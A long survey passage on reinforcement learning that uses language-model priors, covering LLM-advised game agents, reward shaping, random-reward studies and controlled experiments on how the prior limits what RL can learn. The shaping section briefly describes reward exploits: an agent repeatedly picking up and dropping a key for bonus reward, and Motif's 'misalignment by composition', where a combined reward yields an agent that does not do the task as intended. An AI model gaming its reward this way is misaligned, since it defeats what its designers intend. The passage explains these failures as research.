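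Qi and colleagues sometimes restrict their agent to the actions on the list. The probability of allowing other actions starts at 1, falls to 0 two-fifths of the way through training, and climbs back to 1 by the four-fifths mark. During the last fifth, the agent can take any action, so it has time to unlearn habits it picked up from a bad list. They report that this method matched or beat PPO, ELLM and another method based on suggested goals in Crafter and Craftax-classic.

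However, goals are slow to help because the agent first has to learn what each one means and how to reach it. In a preliminary version, which used goals from a program but had no lists of actions, the goals had no apparent benefit in the first two million steps. Similarly, when Jain and Grossmann replaced suggested actions with subgoals such as "go next to the key", even correct subgoals brought no improvement over plain PPO.

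Those first two million steps are a long time for the best agents trained from scratch. The world-model agent of Dedieu and colleagues earned the equivalent of about 15 achievements per attempt in Craftax-classic after one million steps. Qi and colleagues compared only methods without a world model, so their results show that goals improve PPO, but they don't establish whether goals would also help a stronger learner.

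*Select-to-Act* (Zhang, Koziak and Guo, 2026) uses Read to Fight Monsters (RTFM), a benchmark that supplies written tips for each task. One part of the agent chooses the most relevant tip every few steps, and another part acts on it. A small frozen language model turns the tips into numbers but gives no advice. The agent beat two earlier methods that blended all the tips together. This is the closest counterpart to people reading Frostbite's manual, because the knowledge is in the supplied text and the agent has to learn to use it.

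### Rewards from a language model

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, turned a language model's judgements into a reward for NetHack. The game shows a short text message on 10% to 20% of its screens, for example when the player kills a monster or bumps into a wall. The method has three stages:

1. Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, reads pairs of messages from recorded games. For each pair, it summarises what it knows about NetHack, discusses the messages and says which is better, or that neither is.
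2. A small network learns to give each message a number r that fits these preferences. It models the probability that message 1 is better than message 2 as exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), so a message with r = 2 should win against one with r = 1 about 73% of the time.
3. A PPO agent plays the game and earns r for each message it sees, provided that r is above a threshold. The reward shrinks each time the same message appears again in the same attempt.

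An agent trained only on this reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both did better still. On tasks that gave a reward only for reaching the third or fourth dungeon level, agents trained on the game's reward never succeeded, with or without an RND bonus, while the language model's reward produced clear progress. On the easier task of reaching the second level, RND ended up ahead of the language model's reward. Agents trained on both the language model's reward and the game's reward reached the Oracle in about 30% of attempts, a task on which earlier agents had needed human demonstrations to make progress.

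The comparison leaves out some of the experience used to produce the reward. The recorded games came from ten agents that had each trained for a billion steps before Motif's own agent started. Motif used only about 10,000 of their attempts, without the actions or rewards, and Klissarov and colleagues note that videos of human play could be used instead.

Agents without a language model have also become stronger since then. The two-layer agent of Matthews and colleagues regularly visited the Oracle, but it needed 40 billion steps, and its hand-chosen rewards encode some of the common sense that Motif gets from the language model.

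### Potential-based shaping

Adding a reward can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent earns 1 for opening a door, and a designer adds 0.1 for picking up the key. If an attempt lasts 100 steps and the agent can drop the key, it can earn 5 by picking up and dropping the key fifty times without opening the door.

*Potential-based shaping* avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra

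F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted extras add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends on the starting state and on nothing the agent does. Every policy's expected total therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. In the example with the key, dropping it would cost the agent whatever it had earned for picking it up.

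A good potential can turn a sparse reward into immediate feedback. In the ten-step lock, if each state on the path has a potential of 1 and every other state, including the end, has a potential of 0, then with γ = 1 a wrong pick immediately gives a reward of −1. A solver that learns only from its reward then needs at most 31 attempts instead of about a million. A bad potential can mislead the agent for a long time, but any reward it adds along the way is subtracted by the end of the attempt.

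Motif's reward does not have this form, because Motif rewards the agent for messages and never subtracts that reward later. Reducing the reward for repeated messages limits the kind of exploit in the key example but does not remove it, and the policy that maximizes Motif's reward may not be the one with the highest score. Klissarov and colleagues describe a related failure, "misalignment by composition", in which an agent trained on the language model's reward behaved sensibly, but adding a task reward could produce an agent that did not do the task as intended.

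In NetHack, Motif's reward is partly meant to change which policy is best. The agent trained on the score alone rushed down into levels that were too dangerous for it, while the agent trained on Motif's reward killed more monsters and survived longer. Potential-based shaping would leave the best policy for the score unchanged, but the score is a poor guide to good play. That guarantee is valuable when the original reward describes exactly what the designer wants, as a reward for a correct answer usually does.

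### Fewer queries and worse advice

*MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) cuts the number of queries to the language model by storing its advice. Before training, OpenAI's o4-mini receives a description of the task and returns subgoals and short sequences of moves. The agent keeps these in a memory, replaces them when it finds better sequences itself, and deletes those it does not use. It asks the language model for more advice only when nothing in the memory has matched what it was doing for several attempts in a row.

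The memory changes the learning signal instead of the reward. At each step, the agent compares its own move with the stored sequences. The result is a utility U, which is high when the move matches a sequence that the language model was confident about and that leads towards the current subgoal. PPO then uses the adjusted advantage

Ãₜ = η Aₜ + ξ Uₜ

in place of Aₜ. Before the agent's first successes, A is close to zero everywhere, but U can still favour some moves. As training goes on, η rises to 1 and ξ falls to 0, so in the end PPO optimises the true reward. Fading out the advice thus protects the original goal, as potential-based shaping does, but by a different route.

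MIRA used about 30 language-model queries per run on a task in which the agent must find a key among distracting objects, open a door and reach a goal. LLM4Teach, which trains the agent to imitate a language model's choices, used more than 500 and ended with a similar return. LLM-RS, which uses a language model's plans for potential-based reward shaping, made over 50 queries. It learned faster than MIRA at first but levelled off at a lower return. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged but does not guarantee that the agent will find it.

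Plain PPO is a weak baseline here. On three other tasks, in layouts the agents had not trained on, PPO succeeded 2% to 4% of the time, compared with 91% to 95% for MIRA. An agent that chose among pretrained skills came much closer to MIRA, succeeding 84% to 90% of the time. None of the comparisons included an exploration bonus such as RND. On Frozen Lake, a small grid game that PPO can solve, MIRA learned faster at first, but PPO eventually caught up.

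Nourzad and Joe-Wong also tested the effect of worse advice. MIRA normally collects three answers from the language model and accepts a suggestion only if at least two agree, or uses the model's own probabilities where available. Late in training, they removed this check and switched to a language model that gave a misleading suggestion about a key the agent had probably already collected. Learning slowed and the final return dropped slightly.

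Bad advice from the start did more harm. When Gemma 3 27B supplied the memory, its advice to check the door after every pickup wasted steps, and the agent performed poorly. Claude Sonnet 4's advice to explore cautiously led to slow progress, and o4-mini's advice produced the best final result. Nourzad and Joe-Wong gave all the models the same prompts, so these differences come from the advice. Fading out the advice protects the goal, but the agent cannot recover the attempts it has already wasted.

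### What the advice costs

A saving in environment steps can hide a large increase in computing. The table gives the number of queries in one training run.

| Experiment | Language model | Queries per run |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, Overcooked, asking at every step | Qwen-1.5 7B | 2,933 |
| The same, reusing stored answers | Qwen-1.5 7B | 434 |
| Jain and Grossmann, hardest task | Llama 3 70B | about 1 million |
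| Xiong and colleagues, one Jericho game | Qwen2.5 3B | at least 50,000 |
| Nourzad and Joe-Wong, key-and-door task with distractors | o4-mini | about 30 |

The figure for Jain and Grossmann is based on one hint every five steps for five million frames, and assumes that the program generates each hint afresh. They call the cost of queries their method's main limitation and say it becomes prohibitive in long training runs. The trained agent still takes the hint as an input, so it may also need queries after training.

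On their easiest task, the hints cut the frames needed to reach 50% success by 960,000 and took about 24,000 queries, so each query saved about 40 frames. Whether that trade makes sense depends on how fast the environment runs. At 25,000 steps a second, a simulator like NetHack's runs 40 frames in less than two thousandths of a second, far less time than a 70-billion-parameter model needs to write out its reasoning. For a robot that makes one move a second, the same query would save 40 seconds.

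PriorZero uses far fewer steps than the NetHack agents but much more computation per step. A run of 50,000 steps, about a hundred full-length attempts at Zork I, took 35 hours on four GPUs. That is about ten seconds of GPU time per step, roughly 250,000 times as much as the NetHack simulation takes, though the ten seconds also include the world model and the search.

Even in a simulator, a language model's suggestions can shorten training if the program stores and reuses them. In the simpler Overcooked task, Yan and colleagues measured 13.8 minutes of training with stored suggestions, 31.1 minutes when asking at every step, 16.2 minutes for Q-learning without suggestions, and 60.4 minutes for a method that retrained the seven-billion-weight model. Storing answers also gave better results than asking each time, because repeated queries produced inconsistent suggestions. But storing answers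 helps only when the same situations recur. Motif instead avoids querying during training by finishing all its queries before the agent starts to play and using a small network from then on.

Query counts also omit the work of writing prompts. Nourzad and Joe-Wong often needed several rounds of prompting to get useful sequences for the grid games.

### Games the language model may already know

A language model could help an agent because its training gave it good general sense, or because its training data included the rules of the game or the solution. For a new task, only the general sense is likely to be available.

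Memorization is the clearest concern in Zork I, because its map and puzzles are the same every time and players have been publishing walkthroughs for decades. PriorZero's advantage in the game could come partly from remembered text. The ablations varied the training schedule, the reasoning step, the size of the language model and the search, but not the game's text. A model with seven billion weights learned Zork I faster than one with three billion, but this could be due to better reasoning or better memory, since larger models tend to have both. The closet in Detective is better evidence of common sense, since the on-screen text included the direction of the rest of the hallway.

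In randomly generated games, a memorised route cannot explain an improvement. BabyAI draws new rooms for each attempt, so the gain on SynthLoc must come from understanding the instructions. NetHack also generates new dungeons, but its rules and strategy are widely described online, and Motif depends on that knowledge. Klissarov and colleagues chose Llama 2 after checking that it had enough knowledge of NetHack. Crafter falls between BabyAI and NetHack, because much of what people have written about Minecraft applies to it.

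*Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (2021) tested how much an agent relies on the meaning of text. The agent learned Jericho games by Q-learning, without a large language model to advise it. The paper replaced every observation and action with a *hash*, a string of characters that is always the same for the same text but carries no information about its meaning. The agent did at least as well as with the original text on almost all the games. It had been treating each passage as a label for a situation, which is enough to memorise which action works where. High scores on Jericho are therefore weak evidence that an agent understands what it reads.

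Hashing would make a language model's suggestions useless, so it could measure their total value but not its source. A better test would keep ordinary English but rename the objects and rearrange the map, much as Dubey and colleagues redrew their platform game to hide one kind of knowledge at a time. If PriorZero kept its lead over UniZero in a rearranged Zork, the lead would have to come from something other than a remembered walkthrough.

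## Experiments in which researchers set the strength of the prior

Experiments with a language-model adviser don't show how much the model already knew about the game. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the prior themselves. Some have trained small models on text they wrote, and others have raised or lowered the probability that an existing model gives to one answer. They then gave every version the same reinforcement learning. Because the versions differ in little besides their starting point, these experiments can show whether the prior caused a difference in learning, which a comparison of two unrelated language models cannot.

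### A game with a broken lock

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) uses a text game about getting out of a room. An obstacle such as a locked chest blocks the way, and beside it are two tools, such as a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a share ν of cases the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failure produces the same word, "nothing", so the player cannot tell from the message whether the key failed by chance or the lock has changed.

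An unchanged lock gives k failures in a row with probability 0.2^k, and a changed one always does. After k failures, the probability that the lock has changed is therefore

π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k)

With ν at 5%, π is 5% before the first try, 21% after one failure with the key, 57% after two and 87% after three. If the player has time for only one more tool, the hammer wins with probability π and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − π), so the hammer is the better choice once π exceeds 44%. The best player tries the key twice and then picks up the hammer.

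The researchers generated 9 million games with a scripted player that switches tools after k failures with probability π(k). They trained a small transformer (10.7 million weights) only on these games, so they knew exactly what its prior should be. The model copied the script closely, assigning the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two.

They then trained it with GRPO on a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a step limit. Although the key earns most of the rewards, training made the model choose the hammer more often when the hammer was the better bet. After two failures, the hammer's share rose from 56% to 77%. After one failure, when the key is still the better bet, it fell from 22% to 10%. For locks that change 30% of the time, one failure is enough reason to switch, and the hammer's share after one failure rose from 67% to 84%. Training closed between 74%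 and 95% of the gap in reward between the starting model and the best possible player.

### All of the rules or none

In those games the model already switched tools fairly often. To make switching rare, the researchers added a second scripted player, who keeps using the key until the fourth failure, too late to win. The more games this player contributed, the less often the model saw a timely switch, from 1 in 23 decisions after two failures down to 1 in 23,000. They trained ten starting models at each of seven levels of rarity, with groups of 4, 16 and 64 attempts and a total of 102,400 attempts per run.

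The researchers tested nine pairs of obstacle and tool. Of the 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the pairs, 53 learned it on all nine, and 19 fell in between. When the prior probability was 1 in 232 or lower, none of the 90 runs learned anything useful. Training even cut the small probability that the model had given the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key kept winning.

In the successful runs, the model learned a general habit of trying the other tool after failures. In one of these runs, it never tried the other tool on one of the nine obstacles during training, yet its probability of switching tools on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points. This is probably because all the obstacles, including thirty others in the training games, share one pattern, so a success on any of them strengthens the same part of the network. The researchers have not examined the models'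 internals to check this explanation.

### Counting successful groups

Two runs with the same settings could end on opposite sides. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that one number, which they could calculate before training, predicted the odds. It is the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches tools and wins:

D = Σ r × [1 − (1 − qᵢ)^N]

Here qᵢ is the starting model's chance of switching and winning in one attempt at problem i, N is the group size, and r is how many times the run shows each problem. The sum is over the distinct problems in the run. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning to switch was 10% when the expected number of successful groups was about 10, 50% when it was about 35, and 90% when it was about 80.

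A run of 102,400 attempts in groups of 16 has 6,400 groups. Even odds require at least one success in 35 of them, or about 0.55%. If every problem were equally hard, one attempt in 2,900 would have to succeed. But successes in the game are concentrated in a few problems, because the hammer can win only in the 5% of problems with a changed lock, and only half of those allow enough moves for two failures and a switch. That leaves about 160 groups in which a success is possible, and roughly one attempt in 65 has to succeed there.

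Large groups did worse on the same budget because they covered fewer problems that could show a winning switch. GRPO learns about the hammer by comparing attempts within a group, and a second winner in the same group adds little to the first. In groups of 256, the 102,400 attempts covered only 400 problems, of which about ten could show a winning switch. One in ten of these runs took off, compared with nine in ten for groups of 4 or 16. When the researchers showed the same 400 problems eight times each, all ten runs took off.

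Some of the runs that seemed hopeless were only too short. At the 1 in 232 level, where no run had learned to switch, the researchers gave ten runs four times the original budget and another ten runs eight times. Of these 20 runs, 15 learned to switch, and the formula had predicted 15.1. If switching were ten times rarer still, a run would need about 40 times the original budget for an even chance of learning it. This fits the theory of coverage, in which the number of attempts needed is inversely proportional to the pass rate.

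A run can look flat while making gains too small to see, and restarting it discards them. When the researchers split one budget into one, two, four or eight fresh starts, at least one start succeeded in 9, 7, 5 and 3 of the ten seeds, respectively.

The researchers repeated the tests under twelve changes to the training recipe, including model sizes from 1.3 million to 85 million weights. The count of groups always predicted success better than a count of attempts or of distinct problems. But a lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser raised the number of successful groups needed by a factor of two to three, and the fitted formula failed on recipes outside the range used to fit it. Counting groups therefore seems to generalise better than the threshold of 35.

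### Raising and lowering the odds of one answer

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues changed the prior of ordinary pretrained models. The first task was to produce a specific film quotation. They made a "raised" version of each model by training it on a mixture of quotations, one fifth of which were the target, and a "lowered" version by training it to avoid the target. They then trained each version with the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the complete quotation (slightly less if the model added other text).

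Within each model, the prior determined the outcome. Versions with a raised prior started with success rates between 8% and 43% and finished above 92%, while versions with a lowered prior started at zero and stayed there. The unmodified models are the intermediate case. The last column gives the results of training with partial credit, and the last row is a maths problem.

| Unmodified model | Task | Before | After, reward for full success only | After, partial credit |
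|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Quotation | 3.5% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Quotation | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Quotation | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Quotation | 0 in 10,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Maths problem | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |

Comparing rows gives weaker evidence than comparing versions of one model, because the models also differ in size and training. Clay and colleagues say that models such as Qwen3-1.7B failed because they were unlikely to hit the target by chance. But a success rate of 0.48% is about one success in 210 attempts, and the rate did climb to 10%. Given the broken-lock experiments, it seems at least as likely that they failed because the budget ended too early.

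For the quotation, partial credit was based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's text into the target. The maths problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives 67 pairs from the first factor and 51 from the second. Both lists include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. A second language model, with 32 billion weights, read each attempt and gave up to 0.6 in total for five intermediate milestones. An answer of 118, which counts (0, 0) twice, also earned 0.6, and only 117 earned 1. Attempts lost credit for repetitive reasoning and bad formatting.

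This took the model from 3.9% to 92.2%, and some of its solutions took different routes from the one used to train the raised version. The result is striking, but it covers only one problem. The reward's designers knew the solution and the most common mistake, and a designer who knows that much could usually just show the model the answer.

The lowered version's average reward climbed to about 0.6 while its success rate stayed at zero, so it learned what it could from partial credit but never wrote 117. Training it to avoid the answer had probably made it unlikely to write that number at all. This is a weakness of the method, because pushing a probability down to zero may damage other things the model needs.

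In Clay and colleagues' experiments, the models that partial credit helped started between 0.3% and 3.9%. Qwen3-8B, which never produced the quotation in 10,000 tries, still scored zero with partial credit. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that a good enough partial reward can teach behaviour that has "vanishing support" in the base model. Edit distance can guide a model only if some of its attempts are closer to the target than others, and those differences are small when the model never writes anything similar.

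### Rewards from a coin toss

If the prior matters this much, some of the improvement during reinforcement learning may not come from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct.

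A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, and its effects on the policy cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a probability, which they argue breaks this balance and strengthens whatever the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing program code without running it, and the share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90% under uninformative rewards. Llama 3 and OLMo 2, two other families of open models, often gained nothing.

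Clay and colleagues suspected that the training questions also mattered. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on 100 maths questions and, separately, on 10,000 varied chat prompts. Training on the maths questions reproduced the gains, but training on the chat prompts brought minimal improvement on the MATH benchmark and made the model worse on AMC, a set of contest problems.

OLMo 3, which lacks the strong bias towards maths, lost ability with both broad and narrow prompts. With broad prompts, its scores on arithmetic, general knowledge and following instructions collapsed after about 400 steps. With a narrow set of 100 maths questions, its accuracy on school word problems fell from 86% to about 32%, while general knowledge fell only from about 65% to 62%. Clay and colleagues interpret this as the policy collapsing onto its most likely behaviour, which helps only if that behaviour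 was already good. The narrow set had fewer prompts as well as less variety, so the test does not separate the effect of breadth from that of repetition.

Memorization is a rival explanation for the gains. *MATH-500* is older than the model, and the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that, given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them word for word or nearly so, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains largely disappeared on the AIME 2025 contest, which is newer. A third account, in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), holds that random rewards harm stronger models less because those models produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded.

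The most careful test of these accounts compares saved versions of one model. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used freshly generated arithmetic problems, which the model cannot have memorised. They took OLMo 2 at the end of its main pretraining and again shortly afterwards, when training had begun on a more selective mixture of text. They trained each version 16 times, using the same recorded answers and the same random rewards for both.

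| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Both learners saw the same answers and the same coin tosses, so the number of wrong answers rewarded by chance cannot explain the difference between them. Something in the later version made it respond more. The average gains are small compared with those of the best runs, so reporting only the best of 16 would make random rewards look much more effective than they were on average.

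The earlier version started at 2.5% and gained an average of 79.5 points with correct rewards but only 4.3 with random rewards in the same series, so nearly all of its improvement depended on the rewards being correct. A much earlier version, from the first 1% of pretraining, gained almost nothing with either. The later version gained 26.8 points with random rewards, but almost all of that gain came from four of its eight runs, and random rewards reduced performance at some other stages of the same phase.

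Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, training with random rewards raised one version's score on real problems from 20.5% to as high as 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. Perhaps the model was only learning to apply a habit it already had, such as laying out its working.

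Neither memorization nor the clipping of updates explains all of this, and the cause is still disputed. When a model like Qwen2.5-Math improves quickly in a study of sample efficiency, a large part of the gain may be one that any reward would have produced. Only a control run with random rewards can measure that part.

### Knowing every step but not the sequence

A model may fail a task because it lacks one of the required skills, or because it has them all but never combines them. Its success rate alone can't distinguish these cases. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) separates them with a task on five-digit strings. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Each problem requires a sequence of two to four operations that uses each at least once.

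Qu taught both operations separately to three models of one to two billion weights each, until they performed each operation almost perfectly. None of the models solved any of 150 mixed problems in 64 tries per problem. After 150 updates of GRPO, two of the three still scored zero. Knowing both operations did not help these two because they never produced a complete solution that the reward could reinforce.

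After 100 worked examples of mixed sequences, the two models that had been stuck succeeded on 6% and 5% of attempts, and reinforcement learning raised these rates to 45% and 31%. With 300 examples, the rates after reinforcement learning were 99% and 87%.

The third model, Gemma-3-1B, had also failed all 9,600 test attempts before training, yet reinforcement learning raised its score to 48%. Qu found in the logs that the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before training began. Those few successes were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to work, even though the model had solved none of the test problems.

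Models that had never practised the second operation on its own could also learn. With 300 mixed examples, they started below 1% and reached between 17% and 40%. They could use the operation inside a sequence, but still failed almost every time when Qu asked for it alone. Qu therefore accepts that testing skills one at a time has not been shown to predict anything beyond what the pass rate predicts.

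### Fifty bits

Qu supplied the worked examples in a separate stage. Real training text mixes worked solutions with bare answers, and the bare answers may be far more common. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied such a mixture in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. They used *parity*, a classic hard problem for neural networks, in which the model has to say whether the number of 1s among 50 bits is odd or even.

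Learning to give the parity directly is very hard, because flipping any single bit reverses it, so a rule that uses only some of the bits does no better than guessing. It is easy to learn when the model writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, because each step needs only the previous result and one more bit. In the main experiment, 25% of the training examples included these steps and 75% gave only the answer.

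After next-token training on about 10^7 examples, the model's accuracy was 50%, no better than chance, with *greedy decoding* (always taking the most probable next token). The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct final answer. Accuracy rose to 100% after a tiny fraction as many further examples, and the typical answer grew from one token to 50.

The model had learned the working during pretraining. When the researchers sampled from its probabilities instead of taking the top choice, it wrote the full working about 25% of the time and got those answers right. The other 75% of the time it guessed, and half of the guesses were right, for an overall accuracy of 62.5%.

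Greedy decoding hid this ability. Suppose a share p of the examples contain the working. These all begin with the parity of the first bit, and so, by chance, do half of the bare answers. Once the model has written that token, the probability that it is in the middle of a worked solution is

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

When p = 25%, the probability of continuing is 40%, so the most probable next move is to stop. The probability of continuing exceeds one half when p exceeds 1/3, and in the experiments next-token training began to succeed at about that share.

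Reinforcement learning moves p past the threshold because worked answers are always right and guesses are right only half the time. The simplest case is STaR, which samples answers, trains on the correct ones and repeats. If 25 of 100 answers are worked, STaR keeps all 25 and about 37 or 38 of the guesses, so the worked share rises from 25% to 40% in one round. The odds of a worked answer double every round, so six rounds would be enough to pass the threshold even if only 1% of examples had working. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model, provided that the share of worked examples does not shrink exponentially as the number of bits grows.

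Reinforcement learning takes few rounds, but each round must contain enough answers with working to learn from, so the attempts needed per round still rise as such answers get rarer. In the experiments, most settings succeeded when 10% of the examples included working. At 5%, reinforcement learning was unreliable after 5 million pretraining examples and did better after 12.8 million. If it started too early, it could fail even though the answers grew longer, because the model had not yet learned to do the working correctly.

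The reinforcement learning was brief because pretraining had already taught the method, and the model only had to learn to favor long answers over short ones. This makes the comparison with 10^7 examples easy to overinterpret. Forcing the model to write long answers would have had much the same effect without any reward. On inputs of only 11 or 12 bits, next-token training alone sometimes eventually succeeded, but the gap between the two approaches widened quickly with input length.

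The results for multiplication were similar. Small models trained on 808,000 examples of five-digit multiplication, of which 10% or 25% showed the working, scored close to zero under greedy decoding before reinforcement learning and close to 100% after it. With seven-digit numbers and working in only 10% of examples, the models never learned from the worked examples, so reinforcement learning had nothing to reinforce.

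Tsilivis and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 3B on school word problems, after training it on examples of which 5% included step-by-step working. Reinforcement learning quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model trained only on examples with working. It then kept improving, and its solutions no longer resembled the training examples, probably because it was drawing on its much larger pretraining. At that point the experiment was no longer controlled, because nobody knew what else the pretraining data contained.

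### What the builders put in

In each of these experiments, researchers decided whether the prior would include the right behaviour. The scripted player switched to the hammer in a known share of games, and a quarter of the parity examples included the working. This control makes the results easier to interpret, and it is the largest difference from a company training a general model. The company does not know which solutions its training text contained or how likely the model now is to produce them.

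One could measure this by sampling, but estimating a pass rate as low as one in 2,900 to within about a third takes roughly 29,000 attempts, over a quarter of the budget in the broken-lock example. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating probabilities exactly, which was possible because their game has a short list of valid moves. A sample can also mislead badly, as when Qu's Gemma model failed 9,600 times in a row before a successful run.

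The prior also includes more than the pass rate. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that saved versions of a model that solve more problems within a fixed number of tries generally do better after reinforcement learning too. But two of Mao and colleagues' saved versions had the same accuracy, 3.5%, and after the same training with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% for one and 55% for the other.

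The artificial tasks are also short and easy to check. The lock game allows at most seven moves, with a handful of options at each. A hard maths problem takes far longer, and a wrong argument can end in a right answer. Parity has a mild form of this problem, since half of the guesses earn the reward, but the correct method earns it every time. A real model's best method may be right only slightly more often than its guesses, and the odds of using that method rather than guessing would then grow much more slowly than by doubling.

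Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried to use their game with a pretrained model, OLMo-3-7B. On single decisions, the model behaved much as expected, switching less readily after one failure when its prior for the usual tool was stronger. But even the fully trained version won only 60% of ordinary games, mostly because it replied with moves the game did not accept, and the researchers could not run the reinforcement learning.

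## Reinforcement learning on full-size language models

R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in January 2025, was the first detailed public case of a strong reasoning model trained from a pretrained model by reinforcement learning alone. The starting point was DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek gave it no worked examples before reinforcement learning and prompted it only to reason before answering.

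The main test in *DeepSeek-R1* was AIME 2024, thirty problems from a contest for American high-school students. The model got 15.6% right on a single attempt before training and 77.9% after 10,400 updates. On MATH, a collection of problems graded from 1 to 5 in difficulty, accuracy quickly reached 90% to 95% on levels 1 to 3 and climbed from about 55% to about 90% on level 5. These starting rates are high enough for GRPO to work well. Even at 15.6%, if all problems were equally hard, 93% of groups of sixteen attempts would contain at least one success.

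Words such as "mistake" and "verify" also became five to seven times as common in the answers over the run, and "wait", almost absent early on, spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as a strategy the model developed by itself. But both scores and answer length jumped when DeepSeek doubled the length limit at about step 8,200, so the extra room may explain part of the change.

The run took 198 hours on 512 graphics processors, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000. That is about four cents per attempt.

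The same recipe did not work on every base model. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their answers tended to become repetitive as they got longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion weights did improve, and DeepSeek concludes that the base model needs enough capacity. But in another of its experiments, Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 updates, while the instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%. Seven billion weights were apparently enough when the pretraining suited the task, although the failed 7-billion run may have differed in other ways too.

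### One training example

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. In the problem, the pressure of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind's speed, and the model has to find the speed that gives a certain pressure. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.7, though the answer key has 12.8. The base model could already do nearly all of the problem, answering 12.7 in 58% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in 6%.

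The table shows the best score each run reached on MATH-500. Every step used 1,024 attempts, so the steps convert directly into attempts.

| Training problems | Steps to best score | Attempts | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 36.0% |
| One number theory problem | 20 | 20,000 | 64.0% |
| The sail problem | 1,860 | 1.9 million | 74.0% |
| 1,209 problems | 1,160 | 1.2 million | 75.2% |
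| 7,500 problems | 1,160 | 1.2 million | 75.4% |

Training on the sail problem took fewer questions but more attempts than training on thousands of problems. The gain of 28 points from 20,000 attempts is a more striking example of sample efficiency. However, much of that gain may come from better formatting. Before training, the model responded to one equation by repeating the word "Highlight" and gave no final answer. Wang and colleagues report that fixing the format may explain most of the gain from some single examples, and a similarly large part of the gain from the full set. They also chose the best saved version of the model by its test score, which inflates the results of every trained run.

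Their control runs suggest that only the last ten points or so of the improvement require a correct reward. GRPO implementations often include an *entropy* term, which encourages the model to spread its probability more evenly over possible next tokens, whether or not the answer is right. With the entropy term and no reward, the model reached 63.4%. Rewarding only the answer 929725, which the model never produced, gave 64.4%. With the reward and no entropy term, it reached 71.8%, and with the full method 74.8%. Either the entropy term or the reward alone produced most of the improvement. This fits the experiments with random rewards, in which Qwen's maths models also improved a great deal.

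The base model mattered more than the number of training examples. Training on the sail problem alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six maths tests from 22.4% to 40.2%, but raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's only from 17.5% to 19.0%. When trained on all 1,209 problems, Llama reached just 19.8%.

The model was solving the sail problem, the only one it trained on, nearly every time before step 100, yet its average score on the six tests rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt succeeds, so the model must have kept failing some attempts. The entropy term probably caused these failures, because without it the scores improved little after step 150. After about 1,400 steps, the model's answers to the sail problem turned into multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in, while its answers to the test problems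 stayed readable.

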